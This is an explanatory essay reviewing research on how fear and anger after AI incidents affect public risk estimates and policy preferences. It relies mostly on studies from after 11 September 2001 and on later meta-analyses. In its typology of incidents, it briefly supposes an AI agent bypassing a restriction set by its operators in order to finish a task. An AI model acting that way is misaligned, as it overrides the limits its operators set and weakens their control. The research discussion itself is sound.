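# How fear and anger after AI incidents shape public and policymaker risk judgments

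## Why would fear and anger lead to different judgments of the same risk?

People who hear that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has harmed someone, or that a person has used one to do harm, often become afraid, angry or both. Since about 2000, some researchers have argued that these two emotions affect risk judgments differently. They expect frightened people to see more danger ahead and want protection from it, and angry people to see less danger and want somebody punished. Most psychologists who studied mood and judgment had long expected all unpleasant feelings to make the world look more dangerous. If the newer theory is right, the public mood after an AI failure could affect both how large people think the risk is and what they ask governments to do. However, the theory grew out of general research on emotion, and most of its tests concern terrorism, illness and other familiar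 dangers, with few on AI.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's failure or misuse causes harm or nearly does. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses a narrower definition. Its *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for events that cause actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of rights, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The broader definition suits a study of emotions because near misses can also frighten or anger people.

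AI incidents fall into three broad kinds. A system may fail, as when a hospital's triage program mistakes a heart attack for indigestion. A person may misuse a system that works as designed, as when a fraudster clones a young woman's voice and phones her parents for money. Or a system may act outside its operators' intentions, as when an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) bypasses a restriction to finish its job. These kinds overlap, since careless management can lead to failures and weak safeguards can enable misuse. But they differ in how easily the public can find someone to blame, which matters a good deal for a theory of fear and anger.

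People's risk judgments after an incident are also distinct from their policy preferences. A risk judgment is a person's estimate of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and whom it would affect. A policy preference is the government response that a person favours. The two often go together, but someone may think a repeat unlikely and still want the company's directors taken to court, and someone else may think AI very dangerous and trust no government to regulate it.

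### Emotions as readings of a situation

In this theory, an emotion goes with a quick interpretation of what has happened, which psychologists call an appraisal. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth ran an influential test of the theory in 1985, and they describe the method in *From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988). They asked people to recall times when they had felt particular emotions, fifteen in all, and to rate each situation on a set of scales. The ratings fell into six dimensions. Pleasantness best separated the fifteen emotions overall, but it did little to distinguish one unpleasant emotion from another. The unpleasant emotions differed most in who or what people thought had caused the situation. People attributed it to someone else when they recalled anger, to themselves when they recalled guilt, and to impersonal circumstances when they recalled sadness. They also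 tended to attribute fear to circumstances, and fear stood out for its high uncertainty.

*Beyond valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000) defines the three dimensions that matter here. Certainty is how predictable and comprehensible future events seem. Control is how much individuals, rather than the situation, seem to bring events about. Responsibility is how much someone or something other than oneself seems responsible.

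It is obvious who is responsible when a fraudster clones a voice, but when an AI agent gets around a restriction that its operators set, a reader might blame the operators, the developer, the agent itself or nobody. The phrase "someone or something" in the definition allows any of these answers, and appraisal theory doesn't settle which one people will choose.

Research mostly supports the idea that emotions are linked to particular appraisals. *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024), a meta-analysis of 309 studies, found statistically significant support for 75% of the links that earlier researchers had proposed between particular appraisals and emotions. The average correlation was .33, which is moderate to large by the standards of psychology but leaves most of the variation in people's feelings unexplained.

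The evidence linking fear to uncertainty is weaker than the evidence linking anger to blame. In a 1988 study, Ellsworth and Smith reversed the original method. They asked 240 Stanford students to recall a particular kind of unpleasant experience, such as one in which someone else was responsible or one in which they were uncertain what was happening, and then asked what they had felt. As predicted, levels of anger, sadness and guilt varied with who was responsible or in control, but differences in certainty did not produce the predicted difference in emotion. Most of the students also reported a blend of two or more feelings, so the public may not divide neatly into the frightened and the angry after an AI incident.

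### The appraisal-tendency framework

Smith and Ellsworth were explaining where emotions come from. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, two American psychologists, asked what emotions do next. Their answer, the appraisal-tendency framework, runs in four steps:

1. Something happens, and a person reads it: how predictable it was, whether people or circumstances brought it about, who is to blame.
2. An emotion arises that fits the reading.
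3. The emotion leaves the person inclined to read later events in the same way, even events that have nothing to do with the original one. This inclination is the appraisal tendency.
4. When the person then makes a judgment that turns on certainty, control or responsibility, the inclination tilts the answer.

People don't always interpret an event first and feel an emotion second. Lerner and Tiedens (2006) point out in *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* that blaming others makes people angrier, and that being angrier makes them blame others more. An emotion can also begin without any interpretation. In a 1993 experiment, Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards had people arrange their faces into angry or sad expressions without knowing why, and found that this shifted their later judgments about what causes events.

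The fourth step is a limit on the theory that Han, Lerner and Keltner (2007), in *Feelings and Consumer Decision Making*, call a matching constraint: an emotion should sway only judgments that depend on the dimensions it is strong in. By their account, fear should not affect a judgment of fairness, because fairness has little to do with certainty or control, whereas risk has a great deal to do with both. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had found that how risky a hazard seems depends on how unknown it is and how much dread it inspires, which includes the feeling that individuals cannot control it. Frightened people feel uncertain and not in control, so they should rate risks higher. Angry people feel certain and sense that human beings are in charge of events, so they should rate the same risks lower.

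This reasoning uses "control" in two senses, a weakness that matters for AI. Lerner and Keltner define control by whether individuals or circumstances seem to cause events, while the research on dread concerns an individual's lack of control over the hazard. Lerner and Tiedens connect the two by adding that angry people also tend to believe they can still influence the situation. That is plausible in a quarrel with a neighbour, but a person who reads that a distant company ignored a safety warning may be quite sure that its managers caused the harm and still feel powerless to stop the next one. Then it's not obvious that anger should lower the person's estimate of the risk.

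The predictions from 2000 for fear and anger cover only risk, so linking these emotions to policy needs a further argument. Part of that argument comes from the goals that go with each emotion. Han and colleagues cite a study in which anxious people choosing between two jobs preferred the one with low risk and low reward, which fits a general wish to reduce uncertainty. In regulation, the same wish would favour precaution. Anger goes with a desire to move against whoever is in the way, and Lerner and Keltner cite experiments in which anger from one situation made people more punitive in unrelated ones. In policy, this would favour punishment. The following table sets out the predictions. Its last row is this extension to policy, and the rest follows Lerner and Keltner.

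| | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Low: events seem hard to predict or understand | High: events seem predictable and clear |
| Control | Low: circumstances drive events | High: people drive events |
| Responsibility of others | Medium | High |
| Risk judgment | Higher | Lower |
| Policy preference | Precaution: testing, limits, pauses | Punishment: fines, prosecutions, liability |

Fear leads to higher risk estimates than anger does, but an angry person may still think AI is dangerous. Lerner and Keltner reported this difference in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), and a national experiment after the attacks of 11 September 2001 extended the finding to policy preferences.

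### Feelings about the thing itself, and feelings left over

The framework's boldest claim is about emotions that should be irrelevant to the judgment. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes integral emotion, which arises from the judgment or choice at hand, from incidental emotion, which carries over from something unrelated. Fear or anger about a chatbot's dangerous advice is integral when a person estimates the danger of chatbots, but incidental when the same person, still upset, estimates the chance of catching flu. AI often produces a case between the two, in which anger at one company affects a judgment about a rival's product. Whether that anger is relevant depends on how much the two products have in common.

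Integral emotion, the emotion a decision itself provokes, can be a good guide. Lerner and colleagues describe patients with damage to a part of the brain that joins emotion to thought, who kept choosing a riskier financial option to the point of bankruptcy even though they knew it was worse. Integral emotion can also mislead, as when someone afraid of flying drives the same distance instead, which is far more likely to kill them. So fear after an AI incident is not by itself evidence that people have overestimated the risk.

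Psychologists in this tradition have mostly studied incidental emotion, which comes from something unrelated to the judgment. Han and colleagues give two reasons: experimenters can induce it separately from the judgment and so test cause and effect, and it is harder to defend as a basis for decisions. This focus suits the laboratory but leaves a gap for AI, since the fear and anger that follow an AI incident are mostly about AI. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) observed that researchers had seldom connected work on incidental emotion with work on integral emotion, which is about the thing being judged. There is some evidence that integral anger does not affect risk estimates the way incidental anger does.

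Carry-over should also stop under certain conditions. Han and colleagues describe an experiment in which anger about a crime made people harsher towards unrelated offenders only when they had learned that the criminal went unpunished. If they knew the criminal had been punished, their anger did not carry over, even if they still felt it. In a second experiment, people who expected to account for their decisions did not let earlier anger affect the punishments they set.

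Opinion polls are hard to interpret with this theory because it is about fear, whereas pollsters commonly ask about "anxiety", "worry" or "concern". Some psychologists treat fear and anxiety as closely related. Lerner and Tiedens, for example, write that people who are unsure of the cause of a bad event tend to feel both. Others treat them as distinct, and *Emotions and Politics* (2022), a handbook chapter, lists them as separate emotions. "Concern" is broader than either, since a person can be concerned about AI out of fear, anger at the companies that build it, or a calm judgment that the subject is important. A poll that finds rising concern after an incident therefore can't show which column of the table describes the public's reaction.

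### One failure, reported twice

Suppose a health insurer's chatbot tells several customers that they can safely take two medicines together, and four of them end up in hospital. One journalist writes that the engineers cannot explain the answer, that the chatbot had answered the same question correctly thousands of times, and that no known test would have caught the fault. Another has obtained emails in which a pharmacist twice warned managers about this answer, and the managers kept the chatbot running to save money.

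The first story describes an unpredictable event with no culprit, so its reader should feel mainly fear. This reader should give a high estimate of the chance that a chatbot will put someone in hospital next year, and should favour compulsory testing or a suspension of medical chatbots until someone finds the cause. The second story has a known cause and named people to blame, so its reader should feel mainly anger. The theory predicts that this reader will give a lower estimate and support fines, prosecutions and compensation. If a court then convicts the managers, the anger should stop influencing the reader's other judgments. For the frightened reader, the closest equivalent to a conviction would presumably be an explanation of the fault.

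Different answers from the two readers would not prove that emotion caused the difference, because the stories also contain different facts. Even a calm reader could expect fewer repeats because the emails show that the fault was detectable, or more because they show that a company will ignore its own pharmacist.

Even the link from story to emotion is less certain than the example suggests. In the doctoral thesis *Feeling within reason*, Isabella Rebasso (2023) came close to testing this link directly, though not for AI. In two preregistered experiments, 1,842 and 1,325 Dutch participants read short information sheets on subjects such as pesticides in rivers and painkiller addiction. The sheets randomly varied whether the consequences were certain, whether people could control the problem and whether anyone in particular was responsible. Naming a responsible party raised anger by 0.20 standard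 deviations in the first experiment and 0.08 in the second. Certainty had a small effect on anger in the second experiment only, and stressing human control did not raise anger in either.

Contrary to the theory, neither uncertainty nor lack of control reliably raised anxiety. Responsibility did affect anxiety, although the theory treats it as irrelevant. In the first experiment, anxiety was about 0.10 of a standard deviation lower when the text named someone to blame, and the second experiment showed the same pattern. Averaged across topics, participants reported roughly twice as much anxiety as anger in both experiments, but the gap varied widely from one topic to another. In the first experiment, anxiety was nearly four times as high as anger for COVID-19 and only about a quarter higher for falling vaccination rates. On this evidence, the emails about the pharmacist would indeed make readers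 angrier. The story of the inexplicable fault might well make them more anxious, but because it offers nobody to blame, not because the fault was unpredictable. The effects are small, as one would expect when people read a few sentences once. Rebasso measured how the texts made people feel and how they interpreted the situation, but not how large they thought the risks were.

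## What did the original experiments on fear, anger and risk find?

Two decades before Rebasso's study, Lerner and Keltner measured fear, anger and risk estimates in university students. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and three colleagues used the same approach with a national sample of Americans. None of this research concerned AI, so it applies to AI incidents only by analogy with terrorism and everyday dangers.

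### Gambles and life events

*Fear, anger, and risk* reports four studies. In the first, students answered questionnaires about how easily they became afraid or angry, then chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so a preference for one mainly reflects how a person feels about gambling. Students prone to fear tended to choose the certain option, while those prone to anger tended to choose the gamble.

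The researchers also asked students how likely they were, compared with their peers, to experience various good and bad events. Fearful students were pessimistic about their chances, and angry students were optimistic. Angry students' estimates were closer to happy students' than to fearful students', which is hard to reconcile with the older view that all unpleasant feelings make people more pessimistic.

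People who anger easily may differ from fearful people in many other ways, so these correlations could not show that emotion caused the difference in their estimates. Lerner and Keltner therefore induced the emotions by having students write in detail about things that made them angry or afraid. The angry students again gave more optimistic estimates than the frightened ones.

The researchers also tested their explanation. Fear and anger mattered mainly for ambiguous events, where it was unclear how predictable the event was or how much control a person had over it. That makes sense, since emotions can affect a judgment more when the facts don't settle it. Angry students also felt more in control than frightened ones, and this statistically accounted for some of their optimism, while their sense of certainty did not. The evidence for control is still only a correlation, because the researchers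 measured the students' sense of control and did not vary it. The apparent role of control adds to the doubt about whether anger at a distant AI company, which people may feel powerless to influence, would make them more optimistic.

### The national experiment

Lerner's team surveyed Americans nine days after the attacks and surveyed the same people again eight weeks later, according to Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*. The second survey contained the experiment, which Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) published as *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*.

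*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey of people from a panel of 75,000 households, which a survey company had recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. The company invited 1,786 people aged 13 to 88, and 1,030 completed the survey between 10 and 29 November 2001. The researchers dropped 57, including 30 who reported feeling no anger, fear or sadness, which left 973. These people roughly matched the census in sex, race and education, although only 44% of the households first approached had agreed to join the panel.

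The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to anger, fear or sadness. Respondents first wrote about the aspect of the attacks that made them most angry, afraid or sad, in enough detail that a reader might feel the same. They then saw a picture and heard an audio clip about terrorism, chosen because in earlier tests they had evoked the intended emotion more strongly than the other two. The anger group saw and heard about people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks. The fear group received a warning about anthrax, a deadly bacterium found in American mail that autumn. Fischhoff, in *Assessing and Communicating the Risks of Terrorism*, describes the accompanying picture as gloved postal clerks sorting letters. The sadness group learned of a pregnant woman whose husband had died in the World Trade Center.

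These prompts shifted people's feelings only modestly. In *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism* (Small, Lerner and Fischhoff, 2006), the anger group rated its anger at 5.40 on a scale from 0 to 8, and the sadness group rated its anger at 4.82. Nearly everyone was still angry about the attacks, and the prompts changed the mix of emotions they felt.

Respondents next estimated the chance, from 0% to 100%, that each of eight things would happen within twelve months, first to themselves and then to the average American. Three were routine: catching flu, being the victim of a violent crime other than terrorism, and dying from any cause. The other five concerned terrorism: being hurt in an attack, losing sleep over the situation, travelling less than usual, checking the mail for suspicious items, and taking antibiotics against anthrax. Of these five, only being hurt in an attack is a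 risk judgment in the strict sense, since the others are forecasts of how the respondent would react.

Fear raised people's risk estimates and led them to plan more precautions, while anger lowered both. The researchers found the same pattern when they ignored the prompts and compared people by the emotions they already felt. Lerner and Tiedens note that making people angrier about the attacks also changed their estimates of routine events unrelated to terrorism, such as catching flu. The appraisal-tendency framework predicts this carry-over.

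Angry respondents gave moderately lower estimates than frightened ones. Fischhoff's chart of the average estimates, which separates men from women and oneself from others, has an axis that runs only from 25% to 55%. For comparison, women's estimates for the terrorism items in the same survey were 9.7 percentage points higher than men's, after Fischhoff and colleagues adjusted for age, race, party and distance from New York.

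### Emotion and the gap between men and women

Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues found that men were angrier and women more afraid, and concluded that these differences explained 60 to 80% of the gap between men's and women's risk estimates. If that share applied to the 9.7 points above, emotion would account for roughly six to eight of them.

This finding is less secure than the main result. Gender can't be randomly assigned, so the analysis rests on correlations, and a third factor such as past experience of violence could produce both more fear and higher risk estimates. The team also reported conflicting results on whether men and women differed in emotion. Fischhoff writes in his chapter that women reported less anger than men, both before the prompts and in response to them. But in the paper on distance from New York, Fischhoff and colleagues found that gender did not predict how much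 anger, fear or sadness the same 973 people reported. If men and women did not differ in emotion, emotion could not explain why they differed about risk. The analyses may have used different measures, since respondents described their feelings more than once.

### Which policies each emotion favoured

Angry respondents gave more support to deporting foreigners without valid visas, while frightened respondents gave more support to better ties with the Muslim world. *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (Carpenter, 2003) reported that these differences remained after the researchers allowed for people's political leanings. In an account in Schneier on Security's *Security Perception* (2008), Lerner found it notable that a clip of a few minutes could have this effect when people had already had weeks to form their opinions. A reader of that blog also quoted a result from the paper that the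 researchers had not predicted, that frightened people were modestly more willing than angry ones to invest in general capabilities instead of specific solutions.

The deportation result fits the idea that anger favours punishment, although people can also support deportation as a security measure. The conciliation result is harder to apply to AI. Frightened people may have wanted better relations because they hoped to placate a hostile group, and a faulty medical chatbot involves no such group. The finding that fear increased people's plans to protect themselves is the closest parallel to testing or pausing an AI system, but people who plan to check their own mail more carefully do not necessarily want the government to regulate the post.

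### How close the estimates came to what happened

On average, respondents put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack in the next year at about 20%, and the average American's at 48% (Vedantam, 2003, *More Afraid Than We Should Be*). People usually think they face less risk than others do, but both figures were far too high. The United States had about 285 million people, so a 20% risk would mean 57 million casualties in a year, or about 156,000 a day. Lerner told Vedantam that for that to happen, the country would have needed a September 11 "every day and then some". There was no major terrorist attack in the United States in the following year.

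A good part of the overestimate seems to have come from the question rather than the emotion. Many people answer "50%" when they mean they have no idea. In the survey by Fischhoff and colleagues, 19.9% of respondents living more than 100 miles from the World Trade Center gave exactly 50% as their chance of being hurt, and the average estimate was 19.7%. Leaving out the 50% answers lowers that average to about 12%. Within 100 miles, where 43.6% answered 50%, the average falls from 30.6% to about 16%. The adjusted averages are still enormous overestimates. Polls that ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe may also be inflated by 50% answers from people who are unsure.

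The angry respondents' estimates were lower and so more accurate, but still far too high. Fischhoff and colleagues warn against giving any group credit for accuracy after the fact. If a second attack had followed, the frightened respondents would have looked wiser. Nobody can say whose reasoning was better without a formal analysis of the danger as it stood in November 2001.

The experiment measured optimism and opinions, not how well anyone responded to terrorism. The post on Schneier on Security therefore went beyond the result when it concluded that citizens who were angry at their government, instead of fearful of terrorists, would respond more effectively. Fischhoff himself drew nearly the opposite lesson in Medical News Today's *Emotions continue to influence Americans' reaction to 9/11* (2005), saying that angry people may exaggerate the chances that anti-terrorism programmes will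 succeed.

### What the experiment could and could not show

Because the prompts were assigned at random, they must have caused the differences that followed, apart from sampling error. This is an advantage over opinion polls, in which frightened and angry people also differ in age, politics and much else. The emotions were also about a real, recent event, and the respondents were not just students.

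It is less clear that emotion caused the differences. The fear clip told people about anthrax in the mail, and two of the five terrorism items asked about checking the mail and taking antibiotics for anthrax. A calm person might also have raised those estimates after hearing the warning. The writing task could also have reminded people of different facts about the attacks. The effect on flu and other routine risks is harder to explain by the clip's anthrax warning, so it is some of the better evidence that emotion itself mattered.

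The 2001 survey had no neutral group because, according to Small and colleagues, nobody could have induced neutral feelings about the attacks at that time. So the experiment shows a gap between the risk estimates of frightened and angry people, but not whether fear raised estimates, anger lowered them, or both. That matters for AI because a regulator would face a different problem if anger made people complacent than if fear made them alarmed. The respondents also answered within minutes of the prompts, so the experiment cannot show how long a news story affects a person's judgment.

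### Blame

Small and colleagues used the same survey to study how people explained the attacks. Five assistants, who did not know which group each person was in, read the responses and marked any statement about causes. In the anger group, 73.1% of people named at least one cause, compared with 33.3% in the sadness group and 36.6% in the fear group. The anger and sadness groups, which the researchers compared in detail, wrote responses of similar length, averaging 48 and 50 words. Over three-quarters of the causes people mentioned were the terrorists themselves, and the American government was second at 7%.

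This evidence for a link between anger and blame is weaker than it looks, because the researchers counted causes in the same text they had used to induce the emotion. Someone explaining what makes them angry about a crime will naturally mention the criminal, and someone explaining what makes them sad will naturally mention the victims. The wording of the question could therefore have produced much of the difference, even if it didn't change how either group felt.

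The national survey's findings about causes also departed from the theory. In the 1993 laboratory experiments, anger led people to attribute events to individuals, and sadness led them to attribute events to circumstances. In the survey, angry people were more likely than sad people both to blame individuals (58.0% against 29.0%) and to mention circumstances such as religious fanaticism or weak foreign governments (31.1% against 10.6%). Small and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier work concerned incidental emotion and hypothetical events, while theirs concerned integral emotion about a real one. Since AI incidents also mostly provoke integral emotion, the survey is probably the better guide. It suggests that anger may lead people to look for more causes in general, including weak rules and careless institutions as well as individuals.

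### Distance from the attacks

After the same adjustments as before, people who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center estimated terrorism risks about 9 percentage points higher than everyone else did. Their estimates of routine risks and their estimates for the average American were no different.

The gap varied widely between groups. Fischhoff and colleagues found that distance mattered for men, adults, white people and Republicans, but not for women, teenagers, Hispanic or black respondents, or people of other political affiliations. Men far from New York saw much less danger than men close to it. The gap was largest among male Republicans aged 38 to 47, who put their chance of being hurt in an attack at 43.7% if they lived near the site and 13.9% if they did not. There were only 27 men in this group, and the researchers ran many comparisons, so the exact numbers deserve little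 weight.

People living near New York judged the risk to be higher, but they did not report more fear or less anger than people farther away. They may have reasoned that terrorists return to the same targets. So a difference in risk judgments after an incident does not show a difference in emotion. If an AI system fails at one hospital and patients there judge the risk to be higher than patients elsewhere do, they may just be reasoning sensibly that they are closer to the faulty system.

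### A year later

The team surveyed the same people again between mid-November and the end of December 2002, and 582 responded. This time, half received no emotional prompt. The rest reread what they had written in 2001 about their fear, anger or sadness, then saw a picture and heard a clip that evoked the same emotion. People prompted to feel fear were again more pessimistic about terrorism, and people prompted to feel anger were again more optimistic.

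The emotional prompts changed people's estimates of how large the terrorism risks were, but they seem not to have changed beliefs about how particular dangers work. In *Evaluating the Success of Terror Risk Communications*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) asked the same respondents whether they agreed with seven statements, such as the false claim that anthrax spreads easily from person to person. The prompts made no significant difference to these beliefs, although almost half of the respondents agreed, at least slightly, with the anthrax claim, which left plenty of room for their answers to change.

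People misremembered their own earlier judgments. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) compared the estimates each person gave in 2001 with what that person remembered giving when asked in 2002. Overall, respondents in 2002 thought attacks less likely than they had a year before. But they also remembered being more optimistic in 2001 than they had been, as if they had known all along that no second attack was coming. People made to feel angry remembered more optimism, and people made to feel fearful remembered more pessimism. Reliving the emotions of 2001 did not make people's memories more accurate.

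*Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2005) found something similar in separate surveys between 2002 and 2004. More than half of respondents said that their assessment of terrorism risk had not risen after September 11. Viscusi and Zeckhauser had no earlier answers to check this against, but they inferred from government spending and insurance markets that many of these people were misremembering. Fischhoff's comparison is stronger evidence because it used each person's recorded estimate.

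Pollsters who want to know whether an AI incident changed public opinion would face the same difficulty. If they ask people months later whether the event made them more worried, the answers will partly reflect what has happened since. To get a reliable answer, they would need to ask the same people the same question before and after the incident.

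## How well have those findings held up?

Since 2001, other researchers have repeated part of the original work, pooled the results of dozens of similar studies, and measured fear and anger during a pandemic and a presidential election. Their results mostly support the claim that fear goes with higher risk estimates, although the effect is modest. The claim that anger lowers risk estimates has less support, especially when people are angry about the thing they are judging. That is the usual situation after an AI incident, but none of these researchers asked about AI.

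### Repeating the original studies

Lu, Efendić and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of the four studies in *Fear, anger, and risk*. The original paper had nearly 5,000 citations by 2022, but the team knew of no published direct replication. They had some reason for doubt, since the original study of gambles involved only 75 students and a few of the results had narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their paper is a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the team collected any data, which prevents researchers from adjusting their hypotheses to fit the results.

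The participants were 780 Americans, recruited online and aged 43 on average. They answered questionnaires about how prone they were to anger, fear and happiness, then chose between the two disease programmes. The team raised the number of lives at stake from 600 to 600,000 because, after COVID-19, a disease that killed 600 people might not seem like a pandemic. The participants also judged how likely they were to experience each of 23 good and bad events, compared with people of their own age and sex.

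The team didn't repeat the fourth study, in which Lerner and Keltner induced the emotions. The replication therefore shows only how people prone to fear or anger differ, not what either emotion causes. The table below shows how each tendency related to people's answers after the researchers controlled for the other emotions.

| Outcome | People prone to fear | People prone to anger | Match with the 2001 result |
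|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 events together | Less optimistic | More optimistic | Yes |
| Good events | Less optimistic | More optimistic | Yes |
| Bad events | Less optimistic | Less optimistic | For fear only |
| Ambiguous events | Less optimistic | More optimistic | Yes |
| Clear-cut events | Less optimistic | No clear difference | For fear only |
| Choosing the gamble | No clear difference | More willing | For anger only |

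The prediction about anger failed for bad events, which matter most for AI. Compared with calmer people, people prone to anger thought they were more likely to experience events such as cancer, a car accident or being sued. They were optimistic about good events, such as doubling their income or marrying someone wealthy, whereas Lerner and Keltner had reported optimism about both kinds. If the replication is right, an angry person may well feel confident about life in general without feeling any safer from a faulty AI system.

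The result for ambiguous events may have the same explanation. Lu and colleagues replicated the original link between anger and optimism about these events. But four of the seven original ambiguous events were pleasant, and when the team sorted the events again using their own participants' ratings, six of the seven were pleasant. The finding could therefore reflect anger's link with hopes of success and have little to do with ambiguity.

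Anger was also associated with optimism only after statistical adjustment. People prone to anger tended to be prone to fear as well (a correlation of 0.54), and fearful people were pessimistic. Without adjustment, angrier people were slightly more pessimistic (the correlation between anger and optimism was −0.15). The adjustment makes sense for testing a theory about anger alone, but people polled after an AI incident are often both angry and afraid, so the unadjusted figure is a better guide to what they will say.

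The team also tested the theory's explanation using hope, which is pleasant but goes with uncertainty and little sense of control. If certainty and control explain the difference between fear and anger, hopeful people should have been pessimistic about ambiguous events, as fearful people are, but they were optimistic. The researchers suggest that hope may be more complicated than the theory allows, but the result also gives some reason to doubt that explanation.

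Chambers (2024), the editor who recommended the replication, titled his recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, which seems a fair summary. The finding about fear and risk estimates held on every measure, while the finding about anger and danger did not.

### How large the effect of fear is

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, estimates the size of an effect better than any one experiment. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 samples with 9,544 participants. In some studies, people estimated risks, and in others they chose between safe and risky options. On average, fear had a correlation of 0.22 with giving higher risk estimates or avoiding risky choices.

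It is easier to see what this means by comparing two people. Suppose there are equally many frightened and calm people, and that the risk estimates in each group follow a bell curve. A correlation *r* then corresponds to a gap *d* between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.438 / 0.976 ≈ 0.45

The chance that a randomly chosen frightened person gives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen calm person is:

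Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.32) ≈ 0.62

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If researchers paired frightened people with calm people at random, the frightened person would give the higher risk estimate in about 62 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if fear made no difference. An effect of this size could shift a national average, but it is little help in predicting any one person's estimate, because fear accounts for about 5% of the variation between people.

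News of an AI incident might well have a smaller effect than that. The 0.22 average includes studies of people with anxiety disorders, whose results averaged 0.33. The 52 results from experiments that induced fear averaged 0.15, which would lower the 62% to about 58%.

The individual results also ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and Wake and colleagues could explain little of the variation. Results varied much less among studies of risk estimates than among studies of risky choices, though the averages were similar (0.17 and 0.19). This is some reassurance for research on AI, where pollsters usually ask people to estimate risks rather than make risky choices.

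Across 53 comparisons, studies that produced larger differences in fear did not reliably produce larger differences in risk judgments or choices. These results don't support assuming that an AI incident twice as frightening would raise risk estimates twice as much. However, most laboratory fear is mild, so the pattern may not apply to a real disaster.

Wake and colleagues also compared studies that set fear against a neutral state with studies that set it against anger. If anger makes people more optimistic, as the theory predicts, frightened people should differ more from angry people than from calm people. They differed less (0.13 against 0.25). This doesn't refute the theory, because only 15 results came from studies with an angry comparison group and the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant.

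Positive results are easier to publish than null ones, which can inflate a pooled average. Wake and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. The statistically significant results were mostly strong and didn't cluster just inside the threshold, as they tend to when researchers adjust their analyses to make weak data significant. This check can't show how many studies went unpublished.

### Estimating a risk and taking one

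The evidence looks different when researchers study only choices. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers, 2022) pooled 28 experiments that induced an emotion and then gave people an unrelated decision. Anger made people more willing to choose risky or uncertain options, according to the summary by Lu and colleagues, but the experiments gave no evidence that fear made them less willing. Bartholomeyczik and colleagues concluded that the effects only partly fit the appraisal-tendency framework.

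This conflicts less with Wake and colleagues than it seems, because their meta-analysis also covered risk estimates and people who were anxious by temperament. Estimating a danger and accepting one also appeared to be separate in the replication, where fearful people were pessimistic about life events but no less willing to gamble, and angry people gambled more without being optimistic about bad events. Hurd, Price and De Jesus (2024), in *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking*, found that anxious people were barely less inclined to take risks than others, with an average correlation of −0.04 across ten samples.

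Some experiments contradict even the predictions about choices. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) induced one of five emotions or a neutral state in 307 students, then asked how ready they were to take risks. The neutral group was the most cautious, and emotion in general made people readier to take risks.

The source of the danger may matter too. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites an experiment by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez in which angry people gambled more than frightened ones, with real stakes. Yet Wake and colleagues list the same team's work among the few cases in which fear went with more risk-taking, and note that it included risks that depended on how another person might react. An AI malfunction is more like a lottery, while misuse, such as voice-cloning fraud, involves another person's intentions. Fear might therefore affect people differently after a malfunction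 than after misuse, though nobody has tested this for AI.

### Anger about the thing itself

Both meta-analyses concern incidental emotion, and psychologists had generally assumed that integral emotion works the same way. Ferrer and Ellis (2021) tested that assumption in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, a preregistered meta-analysis of eight experiments with 5,336 participants.

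The researchers kept the emotional experience the same and varied whether people then judged the threat that had provoked it (integral emotion) or a different threat (incidental emotion).

Incidental anger lowered people's perceptions of risk, as the appraisal-tendency framework predicts, but integral anger raised them. Even where incidental and integral emotions worked in the same direction, the integral effect was larger, so the 62% figure could understate how much fear about AI affects judgments of AI. Ferrer and Ellis call their evidence preliminary and leave open why the two kinds of anger differ. One plausible reason is that anger about a threat brings to mind the facts behind it. Someone angry at a company for ignoring safety warnings is also thinking about the ignored warnings, which are a good reason to expect more accidents.

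This is the most important result for AI incidents, because the anger that follows them is mostly integral. The original theory predicts that this anger would make people complacent, but Ferrer and Ellis's results suggest it would make them more worried.

The national experiment of 2001 seems to show the opposite, but it had no neutral group. Anger could have raised estimates above a calm person's and fear could have raised them further, which would fit both sets of results.

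A study of the pandemic supports the newer view. Sleboda, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *Fear, anger, and COVID-19 risk*, surveyed the same 671 Americans in May and December 2020. People whose fear grew between the surveys came to see more risk, trusted experts and authorities more, and took more precautions. People whose anger grew also came to see more risk, but trusted experts and authorities less and took fewer precautions.

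Earlier surveys, which questioned people only once, linked anger to lower risk perceptions. Following the same people over time removes the effect of fixed differences between them, such as temperament, that can distort the results of a single survey. It does not establish cause, because someone who came to see more danger in the virus could have become angry as a result.

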